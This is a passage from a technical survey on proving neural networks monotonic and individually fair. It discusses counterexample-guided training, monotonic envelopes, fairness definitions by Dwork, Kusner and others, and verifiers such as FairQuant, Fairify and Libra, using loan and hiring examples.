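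They therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotonic, using each block's output range as the next block's domain. This is sufficient because a chain of monotonic blocks is monotonic. However, a monotonic network may fail this test. For example, if a network consists of two blocks that both reverse the order, the network is monotonic although neither block is.

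Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty on negative slopes in every block, measured at 1,024 random points per step. If a block still fails the proof of monotonicity, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. In networks trained on the COMPAS dataset, checking a two-layer block with 100 units in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer.

With one-layer blocks, proving monotonicity would only require checking the signs of the weights, but that would exclude many useful networks. For example, in one certified network, the product of the weights was negative on 42,972 of 100,000 paths.

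Liu and colleagues also show why plotting a few curves cannot replace a proof. For one person in the COMPAS data, the predicted risk behaved correctly when any one of the four monotonic features varied and the rest stayed fixed, but changing several of them together produced a violation. If those changes are made one at a time, at least one step must violate monotonicity. The plots missed it because they covered only single-feature changes from that person's original values.

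### Training on counterexample pairs

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a solver to find violations, which they then repair. They give the solver a description of the network, with each ReLU written as two if-then rules, and the conditions that define a counterexample pair. The solver either finds such a pair or proves that none exists.

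Searching for the worst pair is slow. It took 48 minutes for one feature of a small network (three layers of 12 units) that predicted cars' fuel economy. For training, Sivaraman and colleagues therefore fix one member of each pair to a training example. The solver looks for the violation with the highest output among inputs that differ from the example only in having a lower value of the feature, and for the violation with the lowest output among those with a higher value. This search is faster and keeps the pairs closer to realistic data.

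The correct answers for the new inputs are unknown, so the researchers assign answers. In classification, a new input gets the label of its training example. In the loan model, the solver finds an applicant with the same debt and years in the job as Ada but an income of 200,000, whose approve score is −279. If Ada is a training example labelled "approved", that applicant gets the same label, and training continues with both. For numerical predictions, the training example and its counterexamples all get the average of their current predictions.

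This procedure reduced the number of violations on test data by 62% on average but rarely removed them all. A guarantee needs another step.

### A monotonic envelope

Sivaraman and colleagues provide the guarantee by changing the network's outputs at prediction time. With all other features equal, the upper envelope is

f⁺(x) = the largest f(x′) over all x′ whose monotonic features are no higher than those of x

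Raising the income in x only adds candidates to this search, so the maximum cannot fall. The lower envelope takes the smallest score among inputs with equal or higher monotonic features, and it is monotonic for the same reason.

Either envelope repairs the loan model, but they lead to opposite decisions for Ada and Ben.

| | Original score | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (income 44) | 30 | 30 | −279 |
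| Ben (income 50) | 21 | 31 | −279 |

The refuse score is 25, so the upper envelope approves both applicants and the lower one refuses both. The lower envelope refuses everybody with their debt and years, because even somebody earning 200,000 would score −279. Monotonicity doesn't determine which envelope is right, so Sivaraman and colleagues choose the one that fits the training data better.

When several features are monotonic, the solver must vary them jointly, because correcting for each feature separately and taking the largest result does not always give a monotonic function.

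The envelope requires no proof about the original network, but every prediction requires a call to the solver. This added a few seconds per prediction for the small networks in the experiments, and the delay grew with network size. Such a delay could be acceptable for a bank processing loan applications but is too long for a car's controller.

### What the comparisons show

Researchers have tested many of these designs on the same two datasets. On COMPAS, the predicted risk of reoffending must not fall as any of four counts of past offences rises. On the loan dataset, the network predicts defaults from 28 features and must be monotonic in five of them. The figures up to 2020 come from Liu and colleagues, the 2025 figures from Sartor and colleagues, and the rest from Krasnov and colleagues.

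| Design | Year | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 1993 | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Min-max network | 1998 | 67.8% | 64.9% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 2016 | 68.5% | 63.7% |
| Deep lattice network | 2017 | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Proof after training | 2020 | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Mixed activations | 2023 | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Limited slope plus linear term | 2023 | 69.3% | 65.4% |
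| Smooth min-max network | 2024 | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| Activation chosen by sign | 2025 | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| Monotonic splines | 2026 | 69.6% | 65.5% |

Results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, although the newest designs improve on them very little. Liu and colleagues' COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large for differences of a tenth of a point to rank the leading methods. The loan test set has about 70,000 cases and a sampling error of about 0.2 points, and the neural designs clearly outperform boosted trees on it. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Even so, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes monotonic boosted trees as the de facto standard in credit modelling and cites a benchmark in which deep networks did no better on standard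 credit data.

The choice of activation may matter more than the architecture. Liu and colleagues' network with non-negative weights had the same structure as their certified ReLU network and reached 67.3% on COMPAS. Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for non-negative weights with sigmoids, almost as good as the newest designs. The two groups may have tuned their networks differently, but we would expect such a gap from the convexity limit. On the loan data, the two versions perform practically the same.

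The networks proved monotonic after training had fewer parameters than those that were monotonic by design. On COMPAS, the certified network had 23,112 parameters, compared with 31,403 for the deep lattice network and 42,000 for the min-max network. On the loan data, the certified network had 8,502 and the other two had about 29,000 each. However, architectures that are monotonic by design need no verification time.

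### When the constraint helps accuracy

The table does not show whether monotonicity costs accuracy, because it has no unconstrained network for comparison. Sivaraman and colleagues do include one. Their ordinary networks violated monotonicity often, with at least one violation for 55% of test cars and 99% of test patients in a heart-disease dataset. Removing the violations reduced the error in some cases:

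| Mean squared error | Ordinary network | Envelope only | Retraining and envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy, three monotonic features | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.81 |
| House prices, monotonic in crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |

Both datasets contain only a few hundred examples, and the errors varied by two or three points between splits of the data, so only the improvement for house prices is substantial. The constraint plausibly helped by ruling out noise that the ordinary network had fitted. On the classification tasks, accuracy hardly changed. More constraint was not always better. When the researchers selected the retrained network with the fewest violations instead of the lowest error, its envelope did worse than the original network's.

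The monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy when the data contradict it, as with asthma and pneumonia deaths, or when the architecture is too restrictive, as with convex networks.

Krasnov and colleagues trained a monotonic network and an unconstrained one to compress images of a blurred spot into three numbers and then reconstruct the images. The spot's width, height and brightness all had a monotonic effect on every pixel. The sum of the three numbers had a rank correlation with the sum of these true factors of 0.83 for the monotonic network and 0.49 for the unconstrained one. But the monotonic network's reconstruction error was about twice as high, at 12.1 against 5.8. The correlation is also a weak measure of how well a network recovers all three factors. Brightness ranged up to 100 and the other two only up to 10, so the sum of the factors mostly reflects brightness.

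They also prove a limit on how many extra features a network needs if its internal features must be monotonic. If N smooth features sort a dataset into separate round clusters, then at most 2N increasing features are needed to sort it into the same groups. The proof splits each non-monotonic feature into a rising and a falling part, then reverses the sign of the falling part so that both increase. For x between 0 and 1, for example, x − x² becomes the two increasing features x and x².

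The theorem applies to classifiers that compare distances between features. It does not guarantee that a monotonic credit score can match an unconstrained one, because recovering x − x² requires subtracting the second feature from the first, which a monotonic output layer cannot do.

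## Which people count as similar?

Monotonicity compares applicants whom a designer can rank, such as a higher and a lower earner. Individual fairness compares applicants who deserve similar treatment, so the designer has to define how similar two people are for the decision being made. For example, two patients with the same heart condition are similar for a cardiologist choosing a therapy, even if one is a far better credit risk.

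### A limit on differences in probability

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard definition. Their classifier gives each person x a probability for every possible decision, written M(x), and then draws the decision at random with those probabilities. A similarity metric d assigns each pair of people a distance, from 0 (alike for this task) to 1 (completely different). The requirement is:

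for all people x and y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. If one applicant's chances of approval, referral and refusal are 50%, 30% and 20%, and another's are 40%, 30% and 30%, then D is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is the difference between the applicants' chances of approval.

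A small example shows why the decisions have to be random. Suppose a lender looks only at income, in thousands of euros, and the metric d is the difference in income divided by 20, capped at 1. The lender wants to approve everyone who earns at least 45. For applicants earning 44 and 46, D is then 1, because one is certain to be refused and the other is certain to be approved, but d is only 0.1. Any other fixed cut-off has the same problem. Without randomness, any two applicants with d below 1 must get the same decision, and a chain of such pairs connects the poorest applicant to the richest, so everyone must get the same decision.

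A lottery avoids this. The lender can refuse everyone earning 35 or less, approve everyone earning 55 or more, and let the chance of approval rise by five percentage points per thousand in between. Applicants earning 44 and 46 then have chances of 45% and 55%, which differ by exactly the permitted 0.1. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 5% of applicants get a decision the lender did not want, and no other rule that meets the requirement does better. Dwork and colleagues prove that linear programming can find the best rule for any metric and any measure of the lender's losses.

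Near the threshold, the lottery can give two people with identical files opposite decisions. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, there is a 20% chance that the one earning 44 gets a loan and the one earning 46 doesn't. Someone with a 45% chance who applies three times has an 83% chance of at least one approval. The lender can prevent all this by drawing one random number for everybody, which amounts to picking a cut-off between 35 and 55 at random. The applicants earning 44 and 46 then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between them, which has a 10% chance of happening. However, once the cut-off is drawn, it still separates people with almost equal earnings as abruptly as a fixed cut-off would.

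A neural network's softmax outputs could serve as M(x), but most deployed networks choose the most probable class. That breaks the guarantee, because the applicants with chances of 45% and 55% then always get opposite decisions. A proof about the probabilities covers the decisions only if the lender draws each decision at random from those probabilities.

Total variation also limits differences in rare outcomes only weakly. If a bank has a 1% chance of investigating one customer for fraud and a 6% chance of investigating another, D is only 0.05, although the second customer is six times as likely to be investigated. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome might be a better choice. Here it is about 1.8. Under this measure, if one person is certain to be refused, everyone must be, because the ratio between any positive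 chance of approval and zero is infinite.

### Changing only the protected attribute

Most fairness verifiers check a simpler requirement that needs no metric. With a for the protected attribute and x for all the other features, it reads:

for all x, a and a′: argmax f(x, a) = argmax f(x, a′)

The literature has several names for the requirement that changing only the protected attribute must not change the decision. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, call it individual fairness, Wurm calls it counterfactual fairness, and Boetius and Leue call it dependency fairness. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls it "causal discrimination" and treats the definition by Dwork and colleagues as a generalisation of it. "Attribute-change fairness" is less ambiguous. The requirement corresponds to a metric that puts two files at distance 0 if they differ only in the protected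 attribute, and every other pair at distance 1, where the requirement has no effect.

A lender can trivially satisfy attribute-change fairness by deleting the attribute from the input, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Conversely, if the domain allows every value of the attribute with every x, a network that is fair in this sense for gender makes the same decisions as a copy whose gender input is always "female". The proof by Athavale and colleagues that recorded gender never changes a German Credit decision therefore means that the lender could enter the same gender for every applicant without changing any decision, except perhaps in a tie.

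Other features can act as proxies for a deleted attribute. Suppose 500 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a lender. In the first group, 400 live in the north of a city and 100 in the south, and in the second group the numbers are reversed. If the lender approves only applicants with northern postcodes, it approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It still satisfies unawareness, because changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity while keeping the postcode fixed does not change the decision. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls unawareness "too permissive" for this reason.

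Removing the postcode as well may not be enough. Suppose three other features each point to the right group for 80% of people, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is right for 90% of people, and a vote among five such features is right for 94%. Dwork and colleagues mention a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men. Deleting his own answer would have done little to hide that information.

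A similarity metric can block a proxy if it assigns distance 0 to people who differ only in postcode. The designer must then decide which uses of a postcode are legitimate. A home insurer, for example, has good reason to consider whether a house stands on a flood plain.

### Letting the other features differ slightly

Two real applicants rarely have identical files apart from their sex, so it seems reasonable to tolerate small differences elsewhere. Athavale and colleagues give this as the general definition behind two earlier fairness verifiers:

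for all x and x′, and all a ≠ a′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x, a) = argmax f(x′, a′)

Under this condition, the network must ignore income as well as sex, because a chain of applicants alternating between women and men can again connect any two incomes.

The requirement is at least as strict as the global robustness that only constant classifiers can meet. If two applicants of the same sex have files up to 2ε apart, and the domain has no gaps, then it also contains a file halfway between them with the other sex, within ε of both. All three must get the same decision, so the fairness requirement implies strict robustness with twice the radius. It therefore rules out every cut-off in income, even if the designer wanted only fairness between men and women.

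The exact version has no such effect, because only the attribute changes: one with five values connects five files and no more.

Gaps between categories again stop the chain if they are wider than ε. With two kinds of employment and three kinds of housing, a network can have a separate decision for each of the six combinations. If income also comes in bands that lie more than ε apart, the decision can depend on the band too. In that case, no two different files are within ε of each other, so the tolerance adds nothing to the exact test.

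The definition by Dwork and colleagues allows small differences without this collapse because its limit grows with the distance. Under the income metric above, the chances of approval for a woman earning 30,000 and a man earning 30,100 may differ by up to half a percentage point.

### Changing what the attribute causes

Attribute-change fairness leaves the rest of a file alone, even where the protected attribute helped to shape it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what decision the same person would have received had the attribute been different from the start. To answer, they need a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from hidden background factors. With Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the person would have received with attribute a′, they require

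P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every outcome y and every possible a′. Both sides start from the person's real file, (x, a).

Take an invented applicant, Eva, who earns 40,000. Suppose that employers pay men 10,000 more than equally qualified women, so that

income = u + 10 · m

where u stands for qualifications, expressed as the pay they would earn a woman, and m is 1 for men and 0 for women. The calculation has three steps. Eva's income of 40 implies that u is 40. Her sex is then set to male, so m becomes 1. The equation now gives the income she would have had, which is 50.

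The three definitions differ on which lending rules treat Eva fairly. The table uses the earlier income metric for the definition by Dwork and colleagues.

| Lending rule | Dwork and colleagues | Attribute change | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve incomes of at least 45 | fails | passes | fails |
| Add 10 to women's incomes, then approve at least 45 | fails | fails | passes |
| Lottery on income between 35 and 55 | passes | passes | fails |

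The plain cut-off refuses Eva whichever sex her file records, so it passes the attribute-change test. It fails the counterfactual test because as a man she would have earned 50 and been approved. It also fails under the income metric, because someone earning 45 is only 0.25 away from her and is certain to be approved. The adjusted cut-off approves Eva both as she is and as a man earning 50, but it would refuse a man earning 40, whose file differs from hers only in sex. With the lottery, Eva has a 25% chance of a loan, but as a man she would have had a 75% chance.

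The results in the first column depend on the metric. If the designer measures similarity by qualifications instead of income, Eva and the man earning 50 are at distance 0, and the income lottery fails. A lottery on adjusted incomes then passes, but it fails the attribute-change test. A designer who believes this causal model therefore has to use the applicant's sex to be fair.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example. An insurer knows that aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and that people of a certain race also tend to drive red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair because it in effect recovers aggressiveness, and removing race from the regression makes it unfair.

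The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only features that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly, but such features can be scarce. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 law students and judged that race and sex had influenced every available feature, including the admission test. They therefore estimated hidden factors. One model assumed a single hidden variable, "knowledge", behind all the grades and scores. Another removed the average effect of race and sex from each score and used what remained.

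| Model | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Scores with the effect of race and sex removed | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% higher than those of the model with all features. Kusner and colleagues also found that changing race shifted the predictions of both unfair models, though less for the one that did not use race as an input. Changing sex had little effect. But they calculated these shifts with their own causal model, so the results cannot confirm that the causal model is right.

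Even ideal data might not settle this. Suppose half of all women earn 30 and half earn 40, while half of all men earn 40 and half earn 50. The equation above fits these figures, with u equal to 30 or 40. So does a second model, where women earn u and men earn 80 − u. Eva would have earned 50 as a man under the first model, but still 40 under the second. Even an experiment that assigned people's sex at random would produce the same four groups, so it could not distinguish the two models. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, and regard causal models as provisional conjectures.

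Some researchers doubt that the causal model adds much. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactually fair algorithms also satisfy demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. Rosenblatt also argues that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal rates counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence in its title. The lending example suggests where the equivalence can fail. If u has the same distribution among men and women, any rule based on u approves both at the same rate. But if women with low u don't apply for loans, the same rule approves a larger share of the women who do, while remaining counterfactually fair to each of them.

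### Can sex change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that these causal models misrepresent what sex and race are. They start from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission. To measure direct discrimination, an analyst keeps the department fixed and changes only the applicant's sex.

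This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that one can change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex, as a social category, works this way. In their view, society's treatment of mathematics as a male subject is part of what being male or female means, not an effect of a separate trait called sex. They compare sex with religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, but a modular diagram implies that all Catholics could attend a Saturday synagogue service instead, and that "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects.

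They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, just as an individual woman can apply to study mathematics. But they object that if an analyst removes what constitutes the category itself, what remains may no longer have the same effects, just as a water molecule without one of its hydrogen atoms is no longer water. They propose diagrams of the practices that make up a category, so that people can debate which of them are wrong.

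Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, an employer can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that a recruiter perceives. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes this focus on perception as one of three leading proposals. Another treats race as a cluster of components and changes those, and the third abandons counterfactual methods for studying discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, call the perception account the predominant view in causal inference and ask what people perceive when they perceive race.

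The objection barely affects the calculation for attribute-change fairness, because the network receives sex as a code in an input field, and a verifier can change that code whatever sex turns out to be. But it does affect what a pass means, since a network that ignores the code may still respond to much of what makes up the category. The objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires a figure for what Eva would have earned as a man. If her career, her field and her employer's expectations are all part of what it means to be a woman in her society, it is unclear which of them the calculation should keep.

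Replacing "sex" with a list of components makes the counterfactual question easier to answer, because a designer can ask separately what would happen if the pay gap disappeared or if the file contained no career break. But someone has to choose the components. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to ours. Counterfactual fairness therefore still requires a judgement of similarity.

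### Who sets the distances?

Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing the metric or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that defining such a metric is hard for policymakers.

One shortcut for measuring similarity is to add up two people's differences on each feature. *Machine learning fairness notions* does this in a hiring example, dividing the difference in job experience by the largest difference in the dataset. If the largest difference is 20 years, two candidates whose experience differs by five years are at a distance of 0.25 on this feature. If another candidate raises the largest difference to 40 years, the distance between the first two drops to 0.125, and the employer must treat them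 more alike although neither has changed.

Another shortcut is to use an existing score. Dwork and colleagues give credit scores and college admission scores as examples of metrics in use, though they remark that a credit score seems to measure quality more than similarity. Using an existing score can also be circular. Suppose a lender rescales its own score to lie between 0 and 1, uses it as the chance of approval, and measures similarity by the difference in score. For every pair of applicants, the difference in approval chance, D, then equals the difference in score, d, so the lender passes the fairness test however biased the score is.

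Experts could judge how similar each pair of people is, but 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues ask how many judgements are needed to estimate the remaining distances to within a factor C. If C is 2 and the right distance between two applicants is 0.1, the estimate could be 0.2, and their chances of approval could differ by 20 percentage points instead of 10. Dividing all the estimates by C restores the intended limit but makes the requirement stricter than necessary for other pairs.

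*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a panel that scores only a small sample of pairs of people for similarity. No method can then guarantee fairness for every pair under the panel's metric, because the panel could consider two people in an unscored pair almost identical. The paper therefore proves a weaker guarantee.

People may find it easier to compare individuals than to put numbers on their similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Ilvento to involve a human arbiter, who can say, for example, whether Eva is more like one applicant or another. However, such answers only put pairs of people in order of similarity. A metric d, half of d, and the square of d all give the same order, but for two people at distance 0.2 under d, they allow differences of 20, 10 and 4 percentage points. At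 least some of the judgements must therefore be numerical.

Judgements can also conflict. Suppose an expert puts Ann and Bea 0.1 apart, Bea and Cleo 0.1 apart, and Ann and Cleo 0.5 apart. The first two distances limit the difference between Ann's and Cleo's chances to 0.2, so the 0.5 has no effect. A chain of many small distances between neighbours can override an expert's explicit view that two people are very different.

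Two experts may disagree for reasons that more data cannot resolve. One puts Eva and a man earning 50,000 at distance 0, because only pay discrimination separates them. The other puts them at distance 0.5, because the man will find it easier to repay a loan. Enforcing both judgements means using the smaller distance, so the first expert always prevails. Averaging the two distances gives 0.25, which neither expert thinks is right.

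Machine learning can supply part of the metric. Dwork and colleagues think it suits distances within one group, while comparisons between groups may need human insight. They suggest building a metric for the majority, then matching each member of the protected group to someone in the majority. If a designer matches Eva to a man earning 50,000, her distances to everyone else are set equal to his. Here the match agrees with the causal model's answer, so both approaches need the same judgement about what she would have earned.

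### Similar treatment can still be unfair

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2021 that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness, even with a perfect similarity metric. One familiar problem is that a lender could meet this requirement by refusing everyone or by offering everyone ruinous terms.

The definition also doesn't specify which applicants should do better. Suppose the earlier lottery were reversed, so that the chance of approval fell from 100% at an income of 35 to 0% at 55. Eva would then have a 75% chance of a loan, and someone earning 50 would have a 25% chance. The differences in probability would be the same size as before, so the reversed lottery also satisfies the definition. A monotonicity requirement would exclude it, which is a good reason to impose both.

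The definition also does not protect groups that the metric places far apart. If every woman earns 40 and every man earns 50, the original lottery approves 25% of the women and 75% of the men. Dwork and colleagues prove that their condition guarantees similar approval rates only when the earthmover distance between the two groups is small. This is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Here it is 0.5, so the condition allows a gap of 50 percentage points.

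One answer is to treat individual fairness as one requirement among several. Dwork and colleagues combined it with the lender's aims, which usually rule out refusing everyone but still allow ruinous terms that profit the lender. For groups that are far apart, the researchers propose "fair affirmative action", which requires equal rates across the groups and otherwise treats similar people as similarly as possible.

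Another answer is to put the missing judgement into the metric. Dwork and colleagues allow this, and compare it to the way some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Whoever designs the metric then has to decide what disadvantaged applicants are owed before anyone can use it to check whether a network is fair.

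## How is individual fairness tested, proved and trained into a network?

Anyone who can run a network can test it for attribute-change fairness by running it on a person's file, running it again with only the recorded sex changed, and comparing the two decisions.

### Searching for unfair pairs

Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou introduced in 2017, automates this check. It generates random files, tries each one with different values of the protected attribute, and estimates how often the decision changes.

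Testing random files finds rare violations slowly, because changing the protected attribute usually changes the decision only for people near the decision boundary. Later methods therefore target files where this change is likely to affect the decision. *White-box Fairness Testing Through Adversarial Sampling* (2020) does this using the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each feature.

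*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that combines test runs with a solver. PyFair runs two copies of the network on inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, then uses the solver to find another such pair that takes a different path through the computation. It found unfair pairs that baseline testing had missed, some of them in networks that had already been retrained to reduce bias. If PyFair covers every path without finding an unfair pair, it proves the network fair, but there are usually too many paths for this to be practical.

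Unfair pairs are common in ordinary networks. Zhang and Sun tested networks trained only for accuracy by flipping a protected attribute for held-out people in six datasets. The decision changed for 3% to 74% of people, depending on the dataset and the attribute.

A search that finds no unfair pair doesn't rule out unfair pairs among the inputs it didn't try. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) report in *FairQuant* that the input domain of one small German Credit network contains over 435 trillion possible people. If 1,000 random tests find no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of these people are treated unfairly, but that could still be more than a trillion people. A guided search doesn't support even this estimate, because its success rate applies only to the regions it searched.

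Many of the generated people could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with ten years in the same job. The German Credit data describe 1,000 borrowers, so nearly all of the 435 trillion profiles are combinations that nobody in the data has. Changing even one field can also cause a problem, because German Credit records sex and marital status in a single field, with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married". A tester who changes this field may change both facts, so marital status may be the reason for a different decision.

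A violation on an impossible file still shows that the network uses the attribute, but it harms nobody. Limiting each feature to a realistic range removes some of these files, but it leaves the 19-year-old's file in because the age and the years in the job are each realistic on their own.

### One network from partition to verdict

A proof has to cover all the files, and most fairness verifiers start by dividing them into boxes. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. It reads an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and the applicant's gender m, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. It hires the applicant if this output is above zero:

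0.2 · ReLU(2s + 1.2e + 0.5m) − ReLU(0.4e − 0.2s + 0.7m)

There are 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and therefore 30 pairs of a woman and a man who differ only in gender.

Their verifier, FairQuant, calculates one output range for all the women in a box and another for all the men. If both ranges are above zero, the network hires everyone in the box, so every pair is fair. Every pair is also fair if both ranges are below zero, because the network then hires no one. If one range is above zero and the other below, every pair is unfair. In all other cases, FairQuant splits the box and checks each part.

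For all 30 pairs together, the output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include negative and positive values, so they don't show whether the pairs are fair. FairQuant then splits the feature that could affect the output most. It estimates each feature's effect by multiplying its steepest possible slope by the width of its range, which gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it splits the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output ranges from 1.49 to 2.65 for women and from 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both ranges are entirely positive, which proves 12 pairs fair. A further split proves the 6 pairs with a score of 3 fair. FairQuant has now proved 18 of the 30 pairs fair, which guarantees that at least 60% are fair.

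The other 12 pairs are few enough to run one by one, which gives the full result:

| Interview score | Experience | Women | Men | Pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0 to 5 years | hired | hired | 18 | fair |
| 2 | 0 to 3 years | hired | hired | 4 | fair |
| 2 | 4 or 5 years | hired | rejected | 2 | unfair |
| 1 | 0 to 3 years | hired | rejected | 4 | unfair |
| 1 | 4 or 5 years | rejected | rejected | 2 | fair |

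The network treats 24 of the 30 pairs (80%) fairly, and all six unfair pairs favour women. A yes-or-no verifier would return the verdict "unfair" and one of those six pairs.

FairQuant can prove a box fair only if everybody in the box gets the same decision. Suppose a network ignores gender and hires everyone whose test result, a number that can take any value, is above 2.5. This network is fair, but in any box with results on both sides of 2.5, the output ranges for women and for men both include zero, so FairQuant can't decide. Splitting makes the undecided box smaller but never removes it. A verifier that tracks the difference between two copies of the network, as RaVeN does, would prove the network fair immediately, because the difference is always zero. An undecided share of 40% in FairQuant's results therefore doesn't mean that the network treats 40% of people unfairly.

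### FairQuant against Fairify

*Fairify* (2022) also proves attribute-change fairness box by box, but it fixes the boxes in advance. In each box, it calculates bounds for every neuron and removes the neurons it can prove are always off. It then uses a solver to search for an unfair pair. If the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that seem inactive based on signs such as the size of their weights. This can change the network's behaviour, so a proof for the reduced network doesn't automatically apply to the original.

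Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on 32 networks, with a limit of about half an hour per network. FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 and Fairify in 20. On one German Credit network, Fairify searched for 30 minutes without finding a violation, while FairQuant found nine in 1.2 seconds.

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Neurons | Share proved fair by Fairify | Share proved fair by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
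|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

The comparison of shares favours FairQuant, which was built to measure them. Fairify stops searching a box as soon as it finds one unfair pair, and the rest of that box counts as undecided. On another German Credit network, Fairify found an unfair pair in 194 of 201 boxes and proved six boxes fair, so its share was only 3%.

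The COMPAS results are probably weak evidence that FairQuant scales to large networks, even though the largest network has 10,000 neurons and FairQuant left nothing undecided. In all seven results, each unfair pair accounts for 0.16% of the input domain, which suggests that the domain contains only about 625 distinct pairs. If so, running the network on every pair would also have answered the question.

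### Finding the biased region exactly

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes Libra, an earlier verifier that can handle boxes that cross the decision boundary. Libra splits the input space into boxes along every feature except the protected one. It stops splitting a box when only one decision is possible there, or when few enough ReLU units could be either on or off. It sets aside boxes that reach a minimum size before meeting either condition.

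For each remaining box that allows more than one decision, Libra works backwards from each decision to the set of inputs that lead to it. It then drops the protected attribute and checks whether the sets overlap. For example, suppose a lender refuses loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all others. Without age, the refusals cover all amounts above 10,000, and the approvals cover every amount. They overlap above 10,000, where age can change the decision. Different computers can process separate groups of boxes at the same time, hence the "perfectly parallel" in the title.

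Libra's output describes which people are affected by bias and how much of the input space they occupy. In a credit network with four hidden units, Libra set aside a quarter of the space and found bias in another 21%.

This precision takes a lot of computing time. On networks trained on the Adult data, Libra analysed the whole input space in under an hour for a network with 10 hidden units, but covered only 37% in eleven and a half hours for one with 40. For a network with 1,280 units, it covered less than half of the space in 13 hours. When the query for that network was narrowed to single white blue-collar workers in the private sector aged up to 53, Libra covered 99.9% of it in about seven minutes. Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the analysed space matters more than the size of the network. However, only one decision was possible in each box that Libra covered for the largest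 network, so these proofs did not need the backward analysis.

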